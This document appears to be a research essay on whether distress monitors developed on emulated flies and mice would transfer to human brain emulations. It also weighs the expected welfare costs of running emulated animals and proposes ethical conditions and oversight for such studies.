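A distress monitor developed on mice could fail on a human emulation because humans differ from mice, or because emulated brains differ from living ones. Transfer is the extent to which a test's accuracy in one kind of subject holds in another. The argument for emulating animals before humans requires that at least some findings transfer despite both differences.

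### Changing the species and copying the brain

The table shows what researchers can learn about a marker of distress from each kind of subject. Each row covers one species, first as a living brain and then as a computer copy.

| | Living brain | Emulated brain |
|---|---|---|
| **Animal** | How often the marker appears, and whether painkillers remove it | How often the marker still appears after copying |
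| **Human** | How often the marker appears, and whether it matches what people say they feel | Unknown until someone runs a human emulation |

Researchers can fill in three of the four cells before anyone emulates a human. To predict the fourth, they have to assume that whatever copying does to the marker in animals, it also does in humans. Suppose a brain rhythm appears in 90% of painful episodes in living mice, 72% in emulated mice and 80% in living people. Copying preserves four-fifths of the rhythm's appearances in mice, so the prediction for a human emulation is

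$$80\% \times \frac{72\%}{90\%} = 64\%$$

Only the effect of copying has to be the same in mice and people. The rhythm can be more common in one than in the other, because researchers can measure that difference in living subjects. A team that took a monitor from mice to a human emulation without first trying it on living people would be assuming much more.

Toxicologists make the same kind of inference and call it the parallelogram approach. *New Approach Methods to Evaluate Health Risks of Air Pollutants* lists its four corners as living humans, living animals, human cells in a dish and animal cells in a dish. In *Parallelogram based approach for in vivo dose estimation of genotoxic metabolites*, Motwani, Frostne and Törnqvist (2017) tried it on acrylamide, a chemical that forms in food cooked at high temperatures. The body turns some of it into glycidamide, which probably causes most of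 the cancer risk. They measured how quickly human and rat liver extracts made and removed glycidamide, and combined the results with data from living rats. They predicted that people's exposure to glycidamide would be 0.087 times their exposure to acrylamide, but blood samples from nine people gave a ratio of 0.23.

Motwani and colleagues consider this good agreement, and it is good enough for a rough estimate of cancer risk. But a distress monitor sounds an alarm when a marker crosses a threshold, and if that threshold is set 2.6 times too high, the monitor could miss most of the distress.

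Regulators use a similar formula to estimate how much pesticide passes through human skin. They multiply absorption in living rats by the ratio of absorption in human skin samples to absorption in rat skin samples, both measured in a dish. According to Allen, Rooney and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective Analysis of Dermal Absorption Triple Pack Data*, rat skin samples absorbed between 0.57 and 8.94 times as much as the skin of living rats in tests of 28 pesticide products at low doses. Scientists had originally expected the two amounts to be equal. Allen and colleagues looked for a property of the products that would explain the extreme cases and found none. The formula corrects for these differences only if absorption in human skin samples differs from absorption in living people by the same factor as in rats.

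Copying a brain could likewise affect some markers differently from others. The survival of one marker in emulated mice would give little reason to expect another to survive, so researchers would have to test each marker separately.

Copying could also have a different effect in humans. Builders can check a fly emulation against recordings of a much larger share of the brain's neurons than they can for a human emulation, so they may miss more errors in the human one. If copying preserved the rhythm in only 40% of the painful episodes where it appears in humans, a human emulation would show it in 32% of all painful episodes, half the predicted rate. The builders would probably also use newer scanners, neuron models and hardware than the mouse team did. They could build a new mouse emulation with those methods and test it, but this would require more money and another mouse.

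Errors in the three measurements also compound. If each is off by up to 20%, the prediction can be as much as 47% too low or 80% too high. Some human markers, such as patterns of brain activity during inner speech, have no animal equivalent, so the formula can't be used for them.

Even with a perfect prediction, researchers would know only how often the marker appears in a human emulation, not whether a computer can have the experience that goes with the marker.

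### The specificity problem

Researchers could use a good theory of consciousness to identify which markers should work in every kind of subject. According to global workspace theory, one of the best known, people become conscious of something when their brain broadcasts it to many systems at once, including those for memory, planning and speech.

Shevlin (2021) points out in *Non‐human consciousness and the specificity problem* that most such theories are hard to apply to anything without a human brain's organisation. If the theory requires everything the human workspace does, it excludes every animal, because no animal has human speech, but if it requires only that a system shares information widely, it includes simple robots. Shevlin uses the term "specificity problem" for the difficulty of choosing how detailed the theory's requirements should be.

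Birch (2020), in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, explains why experiments on healthy adults can't show which systems a global workspace must serve for experience to occur. Suppose a person loses the ability to speak, and then the ability to think about what other people believe. Their workspace now serves fewer systems, but nobody knows how many it could lose before experience stopped. Healthy adults have all of these systems, so they provide no evidence about which ones are dispensable. To find out, researchers would first need to know which animals and brain-damaged people are conscious, which is what they wanted to use global workspace theory to determine.

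There is no obvious place to draw the line between species either. *4. The Negative Semantic Argument*, a post on a philosophy blog, argues that broadcasting in the human brain is all-or-nothing, depending on whether activity crosses a threshold. But across species, the systems that receive the broadcast resemble human ones to different degrees. Shanahan (2016), in *Consciousness as integrated perception, motivation, cognition, and action*, argues that even the case for insect experience is compatible with the theory's core claims, which shows how loosely people can read the theory.

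Birch describes a wider "dilemma of demandingness". Researchers have good evidence that a complete, healthy human brain is enough for consciousness, but this doesn't help them judge a mouse. A mouse or a fly could meet weaker requirements, but the human evidence that these are enough is poor because it has to come from people who can't report their experiences.

An accurate human emulation would largely avoid this problem. It would have the same systems for speech, memory and planning as the original person, so even a version of global workspace theory that excludes every animal would include it, unless that version also requires living tissue. Someone who trusts the theory in people could therefore apply it to a human emulation without studying a fly or mouse, which weakens the case for developing consciousness tests on animals. The problem returns if the emulation is damaged, because researchers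 would then have to judge an incomplete workspace, as doctors do with brain-injured patients.

Birch recommends assuming only that consciously perceiving something makes a group of mental abilities easier to use on it than perceiving it unconsciously does. Researchers would look for abilities that appear together in an animal and disappear together when they mask the stimulus. Shevlin defends a modified version of this approach. The approach wouldn't prove that a fly is conscious, but a group of abilities that appeared and disappeared together in flies, mice and people would be a better candidate for testing emulations than a marker found in only one species.

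### How the brains differ

Flies, mice and humans can perform similar tasks using very different parts of the brain.

| Function | Fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining the senses to guide movement | Central complex | Midbrain and cortex | Midbrain and cortex |
| Learning across a time gap | Ring neurons in the central complex | Hippocampus | Hippocampus |
| Sharing information widely | No agreed equivalent of the cortex | Cortex, with a small and simple frontal region | Cortex, especially the prefrontal region |
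| Describing an experience | None | None | Language areas of the cortex |

The case for applying fly findings to humans rests mainly on the first row. As Birch recounts, Barron and Klein argue that insects are conscious because the insect central complex does the same job as the superior colliculus, a part of the vertebrate midbrain. Both build a model of the moving animal in its surroundings. Barron and Klein rely on Bjorn Merker's theory that the midbrain can support experience without the cortex. Merker's main evidence is children born without most of their cortex, some of whom turn towards objects and seem to recognise their siblings.

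Birch finds this evidence weak. The children keep varying amounts of cortex, which might explain their behaviour, and they can't say whether they experience anything. People with "blindsight" also pose a problem for Merker's view. They have damage to the part of the cortex that first receives visual signals, but their midbrain is intact. They say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet they guess better than chance about what is there. If the fly's central complex does what the midbrain does in these patients, a marker based on the central complex could track processing that is unconscious in humans.

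Mice are a better guide because they have both a midbrain and a cortex. Dendritic integration theory, for example, attributes consciousness to the way certain branching neurons in the cortex combine their inputs. Negro and Mudrik note that the theory was built on evidence from the cells of rodents as well as humans, though its developers assumed that rodents are conscious.

If this theory is right, copying could affect flies and humans differently. Many virtual flies have neurons without branches. A simplification that does little harm to a fly's behaviour could destroy the feature that human consciousness depends on, and tests on flies would not reveal this. Researchers would be more likely to notice the problem in a mouse.

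### Distress that a fly cannot model

An accurate human emulation could suffer in ways that have no counterpart in a fly. In *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) expect a person's personality, needs and goals to change once they no longer have a biological body. They also warn that simplified emulations could develop mental disorders that don't exist in nature.

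Someone who wakes up as an emulation might learn that the original person is dead, that other copies are running, or that their family considers them a computer program. To be distressed by any of this, they need ideas about themselves, death and other people's beliefs. An emulated mouse in a convincing virtual cage has no way to discover that it is a copy, and it probably couldn't understand what that meant.

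Animals can model part of what isolation does. The stressed flies that Lueningschroer-Wang and colleagues filmed had been isolated, starved and shaken, so their behaviour doesn't show what isolation alone does. Mice are social, so they would be a better model. But neither animal can worry that its family has stopped replying to messages. A human emulation might also run faster than the people it talks to. At a thousand times normal speed, an hour's wait for a reply would last about 42 days for the emulation.

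A disturbed sense of self is also hard to study in animals. Researchers could see from an emulated mouse's movements that it misjudges where its paw is, but a person might feel that their hand belongs to someone else, or that they are no longer real. Linssen and Koene also point out that software could erase or distort a person's memories if it misses synapses while tracing their brain. The person might forget being married, whereas a mouse might forget how to get through a maze.

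These gaps matter less if the emulation can speak and people believe it, because it can describe what is wrong. If it can't speak, researchers could compare its brain activity with that of living people who are lonely, grieving or detached from themselves. Mice would be little help in either case.

Linssen and Koene suggest testing a person immediately after uploading, before their outlook can change. Testing this early could also let researchers separate faults in the copy, which animals can partly model, from distress that builds up as the person comes to terms with being a copy.

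### What medicine shows about moving from animals to humans

Medical researchers have much more experience applying animal findings to humans. Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of animal-to-human translation shows that only 5% of animal-tested therapeutic interventions*, collected 122 reviews covering 367 treatments. Among the 281 treatments that scientists had first tested in animals at least ten years earlier, 50% had reached a human study and 40% a randomised trial, but only 5% had won regulatory approval.

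Ineichen and colleagues also report 86% agreement between positive results in animals and humans. For each of 62 treatments, they compared the share of positive studies in humans with the share in animals, then pooled the ratios. The 86% is therefore not the share of animal successes that were repeated in people. If one treatment succeeded half as often in people as in animals and another succeeded twice as often, their ratios could average to 1, which would look like perfect agreement. Overall, 79% of the animal studies were positive, compared with 62% of the clinical studies and 50% of the randomised trials.

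Treatments for mental disorders had the lowest ratio, 0.60, although this is based on only seven treatments. None of the 16 mental disorder treatments in the approval analysis had been successful. Mental disorders are the closest of these cases to distress, so the results are a worrying precedent for a monitor developed on mice.

Smaller comparisons are also discouraging. *Animal to human translation* describes a comparison of six treatments in which animal and human results agreed for three. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a 2026 review of treatments for acute injuries in rodents, found enough human data to classify 83 drugs. Regulators had approved three of them as new drugs for the purpose tested, and four more with qualifications.

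The 5% approval rate is weaker evidence about animal experiments than it seems. *The 5% Problem* (Sueur, 2026) notes that drugs also fail because companies run out of money, can't manufacture them or design poor trials. But Sueur, who favours replacing animal experiments, argues that poor methods don't explain the whole gap, because more rigorous animal studies tend to find smaller effects. The true approval rate may also be lower than 5%, because Ineichen and colleagues found their treatments through reviews about translation to humans, and researchers may be more likely to write such reviews in fields that have had some success.

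### Painkillers that worked only in animals

NK1 blockers are a closer parallel to a distress monitor that fails to transfer. When something hurts, nerve cells release a chemical called substance P in the spinal cord, where it acts on a receptor called NK1, so scientists expected blocking NK1 to relieve pain. *NK1 (substance P) receptor antagonists* (Hill, 2000) reports that the drugs reduced animals' heightened reactions after inflammation or nerve damage but failed in human trials for several kinds of pain.

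Hill notes that anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen, which do relieve pain in people, have the same pattern of effects in animals. The animal tests therefore couldn't distinguish drugs that relieve pain in people from drugs that only seemed likely to.

*Lessons learned in translating pain knowledge into practice* (Becker, Effraim and colleagues, 2023) discusses several explanations for why NK1 blockers failed to treat pain in people. The drugs bind less strongly to the human receptor than scientists expected from rodents, and the high doses used in some experiments may have had other effects. The body may also have other ways to pass on the same signal. Scientists also relied too much on behaviour such as pulling a paw away, which is a reflex and can weaken without any change in how much the animal hurts. Doctors now use five NK1 blockers against nausea from chemotherapy, but none against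 pain. Regulators have not approved one for migraine either, according to the 2026 review *Emerging pharmacological targets in migraine therapy*.

One way to improve such tests is to measure behaviour that pain suppresses. *Effects of Selective and Mixed-Action Kappa and Delta Opioid Receptor Agonists* describes an experiment in which an injection of acid made mice move less. A good painkiller should make them active again, and the opioid hydrocodone did. A drug that only dulled reflexes would be less likely to restore movement. Researchers testing an emulated mouse should look for normal activities that stop during pain as well as reactions that start.

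*Preclinical Neuropathic Pain Assessment; the Importance of Translatability and Bidirectional Research* lists many types of drug besides NK1 blockers that worked in animals with nerve pain and failed in people. Several failed because of side effects. One made healthy volunteers overheat. Failures of this kind don't show that the animal tests measured pain badly.

Migraine drugs that block another chemical, CGRP, have been much more successful. Their development began with measurements of CGRP in the blood of people with migraine, and Becker and colleagues say that animal studies then confirmed the link. This is only one case, but it supports studying humans first and then using animals to investigate the findings.

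### How far the medical comparison holds

We can't estimate $t$, the probability that a test developed on animals works on human emulations, from drug approvals. A drug has to treat a disease, be safe and make a profit, while a monitor only has to track distress, so $t$ could be well above 5%. Some of the reasons NK1 blockers failed also don't apply to emulations. Researchers can silence a group of emulated neurons directly, without a drug that might bind poorly to the human receptor.

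In other ways, emulation is harder. Drug trials involve a change of species but not a move to a computer. Doctors also learned that NK1 blockers had failed from patients who said they were still in pain. A human emulation that couldn't speak would give no such warning, and its developers might go on trusting a useless monitor.

Screening many markers in mice can also select many that don't work in people, a problem drug developers know well. Suppose researchers test 100 possible markers in mice, and 10 of these also track distress in people. If nine of those ten pass the mouse tests, along with 18 (20%) of the other 90, only nine of the 27 selected markers work in people. If the researchers then check all 27 in living people, with the same error rates and with errors independent of those in the mouse tests, they keep about eight good markers and four bad ones. The proportion that works rises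 from a third to about two-thirds before anyone runs a human emulation.

This check on living people costs little compared with building an emulation, so any team that plans to use animal markers on human emulations should do it first, at least for markers that people have.

### Why lower stakes mean less relevant results

The simpler the emulated animal, the less is probably at stake and the less its results reveal about humans. This trade-off is hard to escape in research on distress. Researchers expect findings in mice to apply to humans because mice have a cortex, form social bonds and have stress responses like ours, but these similarities are also reasons to think that an accurate emulation of a mouse could suffer. An animal that certainly couldn't suffer would be safe to emulate, but researchers couldn't use it to learn the signs of suffering. Emulating more flies wouldn't solve this,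 because the differences between flies and humans would remain.

The trade-off is much weaker for engineering faults. A rounding error can make neurons fire at the wrong time in a model of any brain, so researchers don't need an animal with human-like feelings to study such errors. They can choose the simplest subject that could help them answer each question.

| Question | Simplest useful subject |
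|---|---|
| Does the software solve the neuron equations correctly? | A small circuit |
| Can a monitor stop runaway activity before it spreads through a whole brain? | A fly |
| Does a copied mammal brain return to normal after a painful signal? | A mouse |
| Is a person distressed by being a copy? | A human emulation |

A programme limited to flies could prevent many accidents in human emulations, even though it couldn't produce a good monitor for human distress. A mouse programme could do more, but the team should use mice only for questions that a fly or a small circuit can't answer.

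### Findings most likely to apply to humans

Runaway activity is one of the most promising things to study in flies. Whether activity in a network grows or dies away depends on how many further spikes each spike causes on average. If the average is 1.05, activity after 100 rounds is about 130 times its starting level. If it is 0.95, less than 1% is left. This arithmetic applies to flies, mice and humans, so engineers could use a virtual fly to develop software that estimates the average and stops the run when the average stays above 1 for too long.

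Researchers would still have to set the limits on activity separately for each species, since healthy brains also have bursts of activity. Runaway activity is a good reason to stop a run whatever the emulation feels, but it isn't a measure of distress. In a person it resembles an epileptic seizure, and many people lose consciousness during seizures.

Timing errors should also look similar across species. A computer advances an emulation in small steps, and Linssen and Koene explain that steps that are too long can make neurons fire together when they shouldn't. This false synchrony gradually disappears as the steps get shorter, so engineers can test for it by running the same model again with steps half as long and seeing whether the pattern changes. The second run takes roughly twice the computation, but the test requires no knowledge of what the animal feels. Engineers can do much of this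 work on small circuits.

Faulty body signals could cause a human emulation severe distress even if its brain were copied perfectly. A programming error might leave a pain signal switched on permanently, or builders might leave out the signals that the lungs send, making the person feel unable to breathe. Monitoring software can catch such faults by comparing every signal entering the brain with the range recorded in living bodies. The same software could work for a fly, a mouse or a human once engineers entered the normal ranges for that species, although the human version would have many more signals to check.

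Engineers can first test this monitor with no brain emulation attached, so that no emulation can feel the test faults. They can feed it thousands of false pain signals, missing breaths and other faults, and fix the monitor when it misses any. They can then use an emulated fly to check that the monitor doesn't stop healthy runs.

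## How low the stakes are and whether the knowledge justifies the subjects

Most people would mind a mistake with a fly far less than the same mistake with a person, so emulating a fly to try out a safety monitor seems to risk very little. The risk depends on the chance that the emulation feels anything, how intensely a fly can feel, and how many hours the researchers run it. Nobody knows the first two, and the researchers can make the third very large because the emulation is software.

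### Treating the copy like the original

In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg proposed that people should "assume the most" about an emulated animal, supposing that it could have the same mental properties as the original and treating it accordingly. He reasoned that people lose little by being too kind to a program that feels nothing, but do real harm if they mistreat one that can suffer.

Sandberg's rule gives an emulated animal whatever protection the original has. An emulated mouse would get considerable protection, since many countries require a committee or a government office to approve painful experiments on mice, but an emulated fly would get almost none. British law on animal experiments covers living vertebrates, octopuses and their close relatives, so a laboratory there needs no licence to starve a fly, shake it or cut off its leg. Under the rule, it could do the same to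 emulated flies as often as it liked.

The technology writer Matt Webb accepts this consequence in *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome* (2026). He points out that scientists have bred and used uncountable millions of living fruit flies, and concludes that it would be absurd to stop playing with virtual ones. He thinks the fly model is unlikely to be sentient, but the lack of respect for it still makes him uneasy. He asks what people will do with a copied cat or baby if they get used to treating a copied fly as a toy.

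Birch also wants people to err on the side of caution, because he thinks wrongly denying sentience tends to do more harm than wrongly attributing it. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, reply that this depends on how often people make each mistake and how bad the results are, which is what is in dispute. They add that an appeal to caution doesn't determine which mistake to be cautious about. A cautious person who most wants to protect flies will refuse to emulate them, while one who most wants to protect human emulations may want to emulate flies first.

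### How much a fly might count

Birch classes all adult insects as "sentience candidates". Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong explain that an animal is a sentience candidate if the evidence makes its sentience a realistic possibility that policymakers would be irresponsible to ignore, and is detailed enough to identify what might harm the animal and to design precautions. Birch puts insect larvae and nematode worms in a lower category, "investigation priorities". Larvae fall short because their central complex, the brain region on which he bases much of his case for adult insects, is not fully developed.

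Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong object that the more popular theories tie consciousness to how networks connect rather than to any one region. Birch himself calls the classification a judgement call. Still, a team looking for a less risky subject than an adult fly could start with a larva, whose brain has only about 3,000 neurons, or with a worm. However, scientists may have studied these animals too little to find evidence of consciousness.

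Being a sentience candidate means passing a threshold, so it gives no probability to use in a calculation. The eight criteria for insect pain don't give one either. If a fly meets six of them, that is strong evidence that it feels pain, but nobody has worked out how probable that makes it.

Some researchers estimate an animal's welfare range, the distance between the best and worst states it can experience, as a fraction of a human's. The research organisation Rethink Priorities published widely used estimates in 2023. Its researchers listed traits that might be signs of intense feeling, such as anxiety-like behaviour, recorded which species show them, and combined the results under several models. The black soldier fly was the closest animal to a fruit fly among the species they assessed. After a discount for the chance that these flies feel nothing, its median estimate was 0.013, with a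 plausible range from 0 to about 0.2.

A fruit fly has about 166,000 neurons and a human brain about 86 billion, so counting neurons instead would give a fly about two millionths of the weight of a human. The two methods differ by a factor of more than 5,000. Neither is well supported, because nobody has shown that intensity of feeling rises with the number of neurons or with the number of traits on a list.

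Even tiny moral weights can lead to drastic conclusions. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong suppose that insects have a millionth of a human's capacity for pleasure and pain, and that moral concern should be proportional to that capacity. There are about 10<sup>19</sup> insects, so together they would matter as much as ten trillion people, more than a thousand times the human population. They also imagine a runaway trolley that will destroy either a colony of ten million ants or your neighbour. They take no stand on whether people should accept such conclusions or reject the principles that lead to them.

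This worry has less force for emulated flies than for wild insects, because giving emulated flies their full calculated weight would mostly require researchers to start fewer programs, while doing the same for wild insects might require people to give up cities. But someone who thinks no number of fly-sized harms can add up to one serious human harm will reject any total for emulated flies, however carefully a team chooses the numbers.

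### What copying does to the sum

Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that living flies are sentient, and a 0.2 chance that an emulated fly is sentient if living ones are. Let an hour at a fly's worst count for 0.01 of an hour at a human's worst. These numbers are illustrative. A team that runs the emulation 10,000 times for 10 hours each, with every hour as bad as a fly's hours can be, should expect to cause

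$$10{,}000 \times 10 \times 0.3 \times 0.2 \times 0.01 = 60$$

human-equivalent hours of suffering. One run accounts for 0.006 hours, or about 22 seconds. Ten million runs bring the total to 60,000 hours, which is nearly seven years.

If a human emulation spends ten hours in equally severe distress and also has a 0.2 chance of being sentient, the expected harm is two hours of distress, about the same as from 330 runs of the fly emulation. It is therefore very plausible that a single fly run puts less at stake than a human run, but this may be false for a whole research programme.

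Running a fly emulation 330 times is easy. *The Fruit Fly Brain That Woke Up in Minecraft* (Pinheiro, 2026) reports that the wiring file in one Minecraft add-on is about 23 megabytes compressed, smaller than many phone apps. Everyone who downloads the add-on gets a copy. The size is plausible, since the uncompressed file works out to about seven bytes for each of its 6.3 million connections.

Computation is cheap too. A hobbyist's project page, *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026), describes a model of all 166,700 neurons in the male map running on a gaming graphics card, an RTX 3070 Ti. The card simulates 20 milliseconds of the fly's time in about 14 milliseconds, so simulating ten hours takes just under seven. It draws up to 290 watts, so at 15 cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs about 30 cents.

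The table shows what a team would get for its money if it wanted to know how often an alarm goes off in one emulated fly. The margin of error is for an alarm that goes off half the time:

$$\text{margin} \approx 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of runs.

| Runs of 10 hours | Margin of error | Human-equivalent hours | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±10 percentage points | 0.6 | $30 |
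| 10,000 | ±1 point | 60 | $3,000 |
| 10 million | ±0.03 points | 60,000 | $3 million |

Each tenfold gain in precision requires a hundred times as many runs, and so causes a hundred times the expected harm. Few decisions could depend on the difference between ±1 point and ±0.03 points. But a $3 million electricity bill would hardly deter a laboratory that has spent $100 million building an emulation, so cost alone won't limit the number of runs.

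The total also depends heavily on the assumptions. The next table changes one of them at a time.

| Assumption | 10,000 runs | 10 million runs |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 60 hours | 60,000 hours |
| The emulation is certain to be sentient if flies are | 300 hours | 300,000 hours |
| A fly counts in proportion to its neurons | 43 seconds | 12 hours |
| A fly's suffering counts as much as a human's | 6,000 hours | 6 million hours |

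The second row is what Sandberg's rule suggests assuming when deciding how to treat emulations. The last row is close to a view that the philosopher Jeff Sebo takes seriously in *The Moral Circle*, that every being that matters morally has an equal stake in life. Someone who relies only on neuron counts can regard even ten million runs as a minor matter, but anyone who gives the other views some credence can't, because the large totals dominate a weighted average across the views. A 1% chance that the last row is right adds 60,000 hours to the expected harm of ten million runs, as much as the original assumptions produce on their own.

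A small, well-designed experiment looks harmless on almost all these views. The test described earlier, of learning across a time gap, would give the intact emulation 1,120 heat punishments. If each lasted a minute and was as bad as anything a fly can feel, the total under the first set of assumptions would be about 40 human-equivalent seconds.

### The flies of September 2026

Three days after Januszewski and Jain announced the male fly map, the software engineer Alex Wormuth posted that he was training it to play the shooting game Doom, according to Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026). By the end of the month, Webb could cite hundreds of demonstrations. Hobbyists had made virtual flies walk across computer desktops, play the rhythm game Beat Saber and trade cryptocurrency.

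In Wormuth's version, each frame of the game stimulates the model's sensory neurons, and the program turns the resulting activity into game controls. According to TechSpot's *Google mapped a fly's nervous system and developers are using it* (2026), the program stimulates two PPL101 dopamine cells when the player takes damage. In living flies, these cells help signal punishment. Wormuth wanted to see whether the fly would learn to survive, and put the training on a live web page. Jessica Paquette connected the map to Super Mario 64 "just for fun", and her first clip shows Mario repeatedly flying into a wall.

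Mineault mentions a Reddit user who suggested that people were torturing the virtual fly. The punishment signal in Doom is the closest thing to torture in these accounts, but it is still far from torture. Stimulating two cells in a simplified network may only change some connection strengths, but in a much more accurate emulation, the same signal could be as unpleasant as heat is to a living fly.

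Mineault dismisses the worry on technical grounds. He looked for the source code behind the demonstrations and found that most of them don't complete a loop from sensation to movement through the fly's own wiring. The Beat Saber fly had practised on a single song and made little use of what it saw, so it couldn't play others. Other hobbyists trained a flexible artificial network on top of the map or adjusted the map's own connections during training, and in either case the fly's wiring hardly matters. *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) describes the extreme case, a fly body that walked with a worm's connectome.

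Mineault also points to the biology missing from the map, such as the exact strength of each synapse. These are good reasons not to treat a fly's score at Beat Saber as evidence of experience. They are less conclusive about whether the network feels anything, since a person lying still with closed eyes doesn't complete much of a loop either. The loop argument also doesn't apply to *Fly Rig Anatomy*, in which a webcam supplies the model's vision, its motor neurons drive a small walking machine, and the machine's motion sensors feed back into the model's senses of balance and leg position. The missing biology is the stronger argument, because all these models lack most of what might make a fly's life go well or badly for it.

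Michael Andregg, Eon's chief executive, is less sure than Mineault. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026) reports that after Eon released its virtual fly in March, he wrote that nobody knows what the fly's experience is, but "we take the possibility seriously". Eon benefits if people believe its fly is remarkable. But if it does take the possibility seriously, it should at least record how many hours it runs the fly.

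The number of downloads or players would be a poor measure of how much fly experience there might be, so regulators would need to know how many hours of live simulation took place. In the blackjack game *FlyJack*, a fly appears to decide whether to take another card, but each decision replays one of five trials that the developer simulated in advance. A million people could play it without producing any new spikes. The Doom fly, by contrast, has to run its network every time it plays.

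### Standards from animal research

Laboratories that use living animals already have standards for limiting harm. The oldest are the "3 Rs" of William Russell and Rex Burch, who asked scientists to replace sentient animals with other models where possible, reduce the number of animals to the minimum needed for statistically valid results, and refine their methods to cause less suffering.

For emulations, replacement means using something even less likely to feel. A team can often use a recording of an earlier run, as in the blackjack game, or a circuit of a few hundred neurons. Reduction means deciding how precise an answer has to be and stopping once it is that precise. Refinement includes shorter trials, milder stimuli and virtual painkillers at the end of each trial.

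The 3 Rs take for granted that the experiment is worth doing. The philosophers Tom Beauchamp and David DeGrazia wanted researchers to justify that as well, and proposed six principles:

1. No other method could answer the question.
2. Society can expect to gain more from the research than it pays for it.
3. The expected gain is valuable enough to justify the harm to the animals.
4. The researchers cause no unnecessary harm.
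5. They meet the animals' basic needs, unless the experiment itself unavoidably prevents it and has enough value to justify that.
6. They don't make animals endure severe suffering for a long time, except perhaps in extraordinary cases.

Savulescu, in *The Six Principles, Philosophy, and Applying Human Ethics to Animals*, calls the six principles perhaps the most constructive step in the ethics of animal experiments in 50 years, but finds some of them less definite than they look. Another method often exists but is slow or expensive, so the first principle depends on whether there is a *reasonable* alternative. Deciding what is reasonable brings back the problem of weighing human interests against animal ones. He warns that people can fudge this by overestimating the benefit or underestimating the harm. Both are easy to do with emulations, because the benefit depends on human emulations that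 don't exist and the harm depends on experiences that nobody can detect.

Beauchamp and DeGrazia's list of basic needs includes food, rest, stimulation, freedom of movement and, for social species, company. The Eon fly has no hunger, so it doesn't need food. A more accurate emulation that felt hunger would, and an emulated mouse would probably need other mice. Builders who add hunger or loneliness to make their model more faithful therefore take on a duty to feed the animal or give it company. Unlike people who keep caged mice, they can also switch the animal off between trials, which is better than leaving it awake in an empty world.

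Savulescu adds that researchers should create a sentient being as a research subject only if they can give it a minimally decent life. A run that starts with a burn and ends 20 seconds later would clearly fail this standard. A team could instead give the emulated mouse several hours of food, play and sleep around each painful trial. Those hours would matter only if the mouse is sentient, which is also the only case in which the pain matters. But they are good only if the emulation works properly, and in a faulty one they could add to the suffering.

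Another option is to build an animal that can't feel pain. Savulescu considers it wrong, other things being equal, to remove an existing animal's capacity for pain, assuming this would make its life worse, for example because it would injure itself. An emulated fly's keepers could reverse any injury it did to itself, so this objection mostly disappears. Teams could leave pain out from the start if they study vision or walking, but not if they study distress.

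Researchers should measure the upper limit on suffering in the animal's time, because an emulation can run faster than a living animal. If someone mistakenly left a mouse in pain overnight at a thousand times normal speed, it would go through more than a year of pain in ten hours. The program should therefore enforce the limit automatically.

### Conditions for creating an emulated animal

Together, these standards would require a study that creates an emulated animal to meet the following conditions:

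1. **No existing subject can answer the question.** Living animals, human volunteers, small circuits and recordings of earlier runs all come first.
2. **The answer would change a decision.** Someone with the power to act says in advance which result would lead them to do what.
3. **The expected benefit exceeds the expected harm.** The team counts faulty early versions and scrambled controls as well as the runs it reports, and repeats the sum with less convenient assumptions.
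4. **There is a cap on runs.** It limits total hours in the animal's time, includes every copy and restart, and can't be raised by the team alone.
5. **Someone can stop it.** The program ends a run when distress passes a limit, and a person outside the team can end the study.
6. **The file stays under control.** The team decides before it starts who may keep a copy of the animal and what they may do with it.

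The second condition is stricter than it looks. In the earlier calculation, a developer with 10 to gain from a good run should rely on a test only if its chance of working on human emulations is above 64%. If fly research raised that chance from 30% to 50%, scientists would have learned a lot, but the developer still wouldn't use the test. A study can also fail to meet the condition because the developer has already decided to go ahead whatever the result.

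To check the third condition, the team has to measure benefit and harm in the same units. Suppose the severe distress scored at −100 in that calculation stands for 1,000 hours of human suffering, which makes one unit equal to 10 hours. Using emulated animals to raise the test's chance of working from 75% to 80% added about 0.6 units of benefit, or six hours, per human emulation. At that rate, 10,000 fly runs with a total harm of 60 hours would be justified once the test had guided decisions about ten human emulations, and ten million runs would be justified after 10,000. An improvement of five percentage points may be too high an estimate for a study of flies, which have so little in common with people.

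Testing a monitor for runaway activity on an emulated fly could meet all six conditions once engineers have finished with small circuits, provided that they promise to fix or withhold a monitor that fails. The test requires a whole working brain but does not require causing pain. A painful learning test meant to show that an emulated fly is conscious would fail the second condition, because a faithful copy would pass whether or not it had experiences. A painful experiment on an emulated mouse might meet the conditions if someone were seriously preparing a human emulation and recordings from living mice had left a specific question open, but in 2026 nobody is close to that point.

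The Doom fly meets hardly any of the conditions. But under the first set of assumptions, running it for an hour would do at most about two seconds' worth of human-equivalent harm, and the chance that such a crude model is sentient is surely far below the 0.2 used in the calculation. Banning hobby projects like this one would be an overreaction. It would make more sense to agree now on how accurate an emulation must be before the conditions apply.

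### Who would enforce the conditions

Chomanski, who raised the problem of an emulation's dependence on whoever controls its hardware, argues in *Sims and Vulnerability* that protecting both animal-like and human-like emulations is more a matter of designing institutions than of individual ethics. A considerate researcher may change jobs, run out of money or sell the company, and the emulated mouse's treatment would then depend on whoever took over.

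An ethics committee is the obvious body to judge whether a study is justified, but the people who run most of the virtual flies of 2026 don't answer to one. Birch would have panels of ordinary citizens decide which precautions are proportionate. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong doubt that such panels could master the science or meet often enough to keep up with it, and expect them to favour human interests. For emulations, a panel could avoid some of this work by setting general limits, such as a cap on running time for each species and level of accuracy, and leaving individual studies to a committee.

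Neither body could do much about the fly maps, which are already public, so limits on fly emulations will depend largely on goodwill. The funders of a mouse emulation could insist on the conditions before paying. They could require the builders to keep the mouse on their own machines, run experiments that outside researchers send in, and publish the recordings and the number of hours it ran. This would slow other scientists and make the work harder to check. But if the builders posted the mouse online as freely as others have posted the fly, nobody could enforce a cap on how often people ran it.
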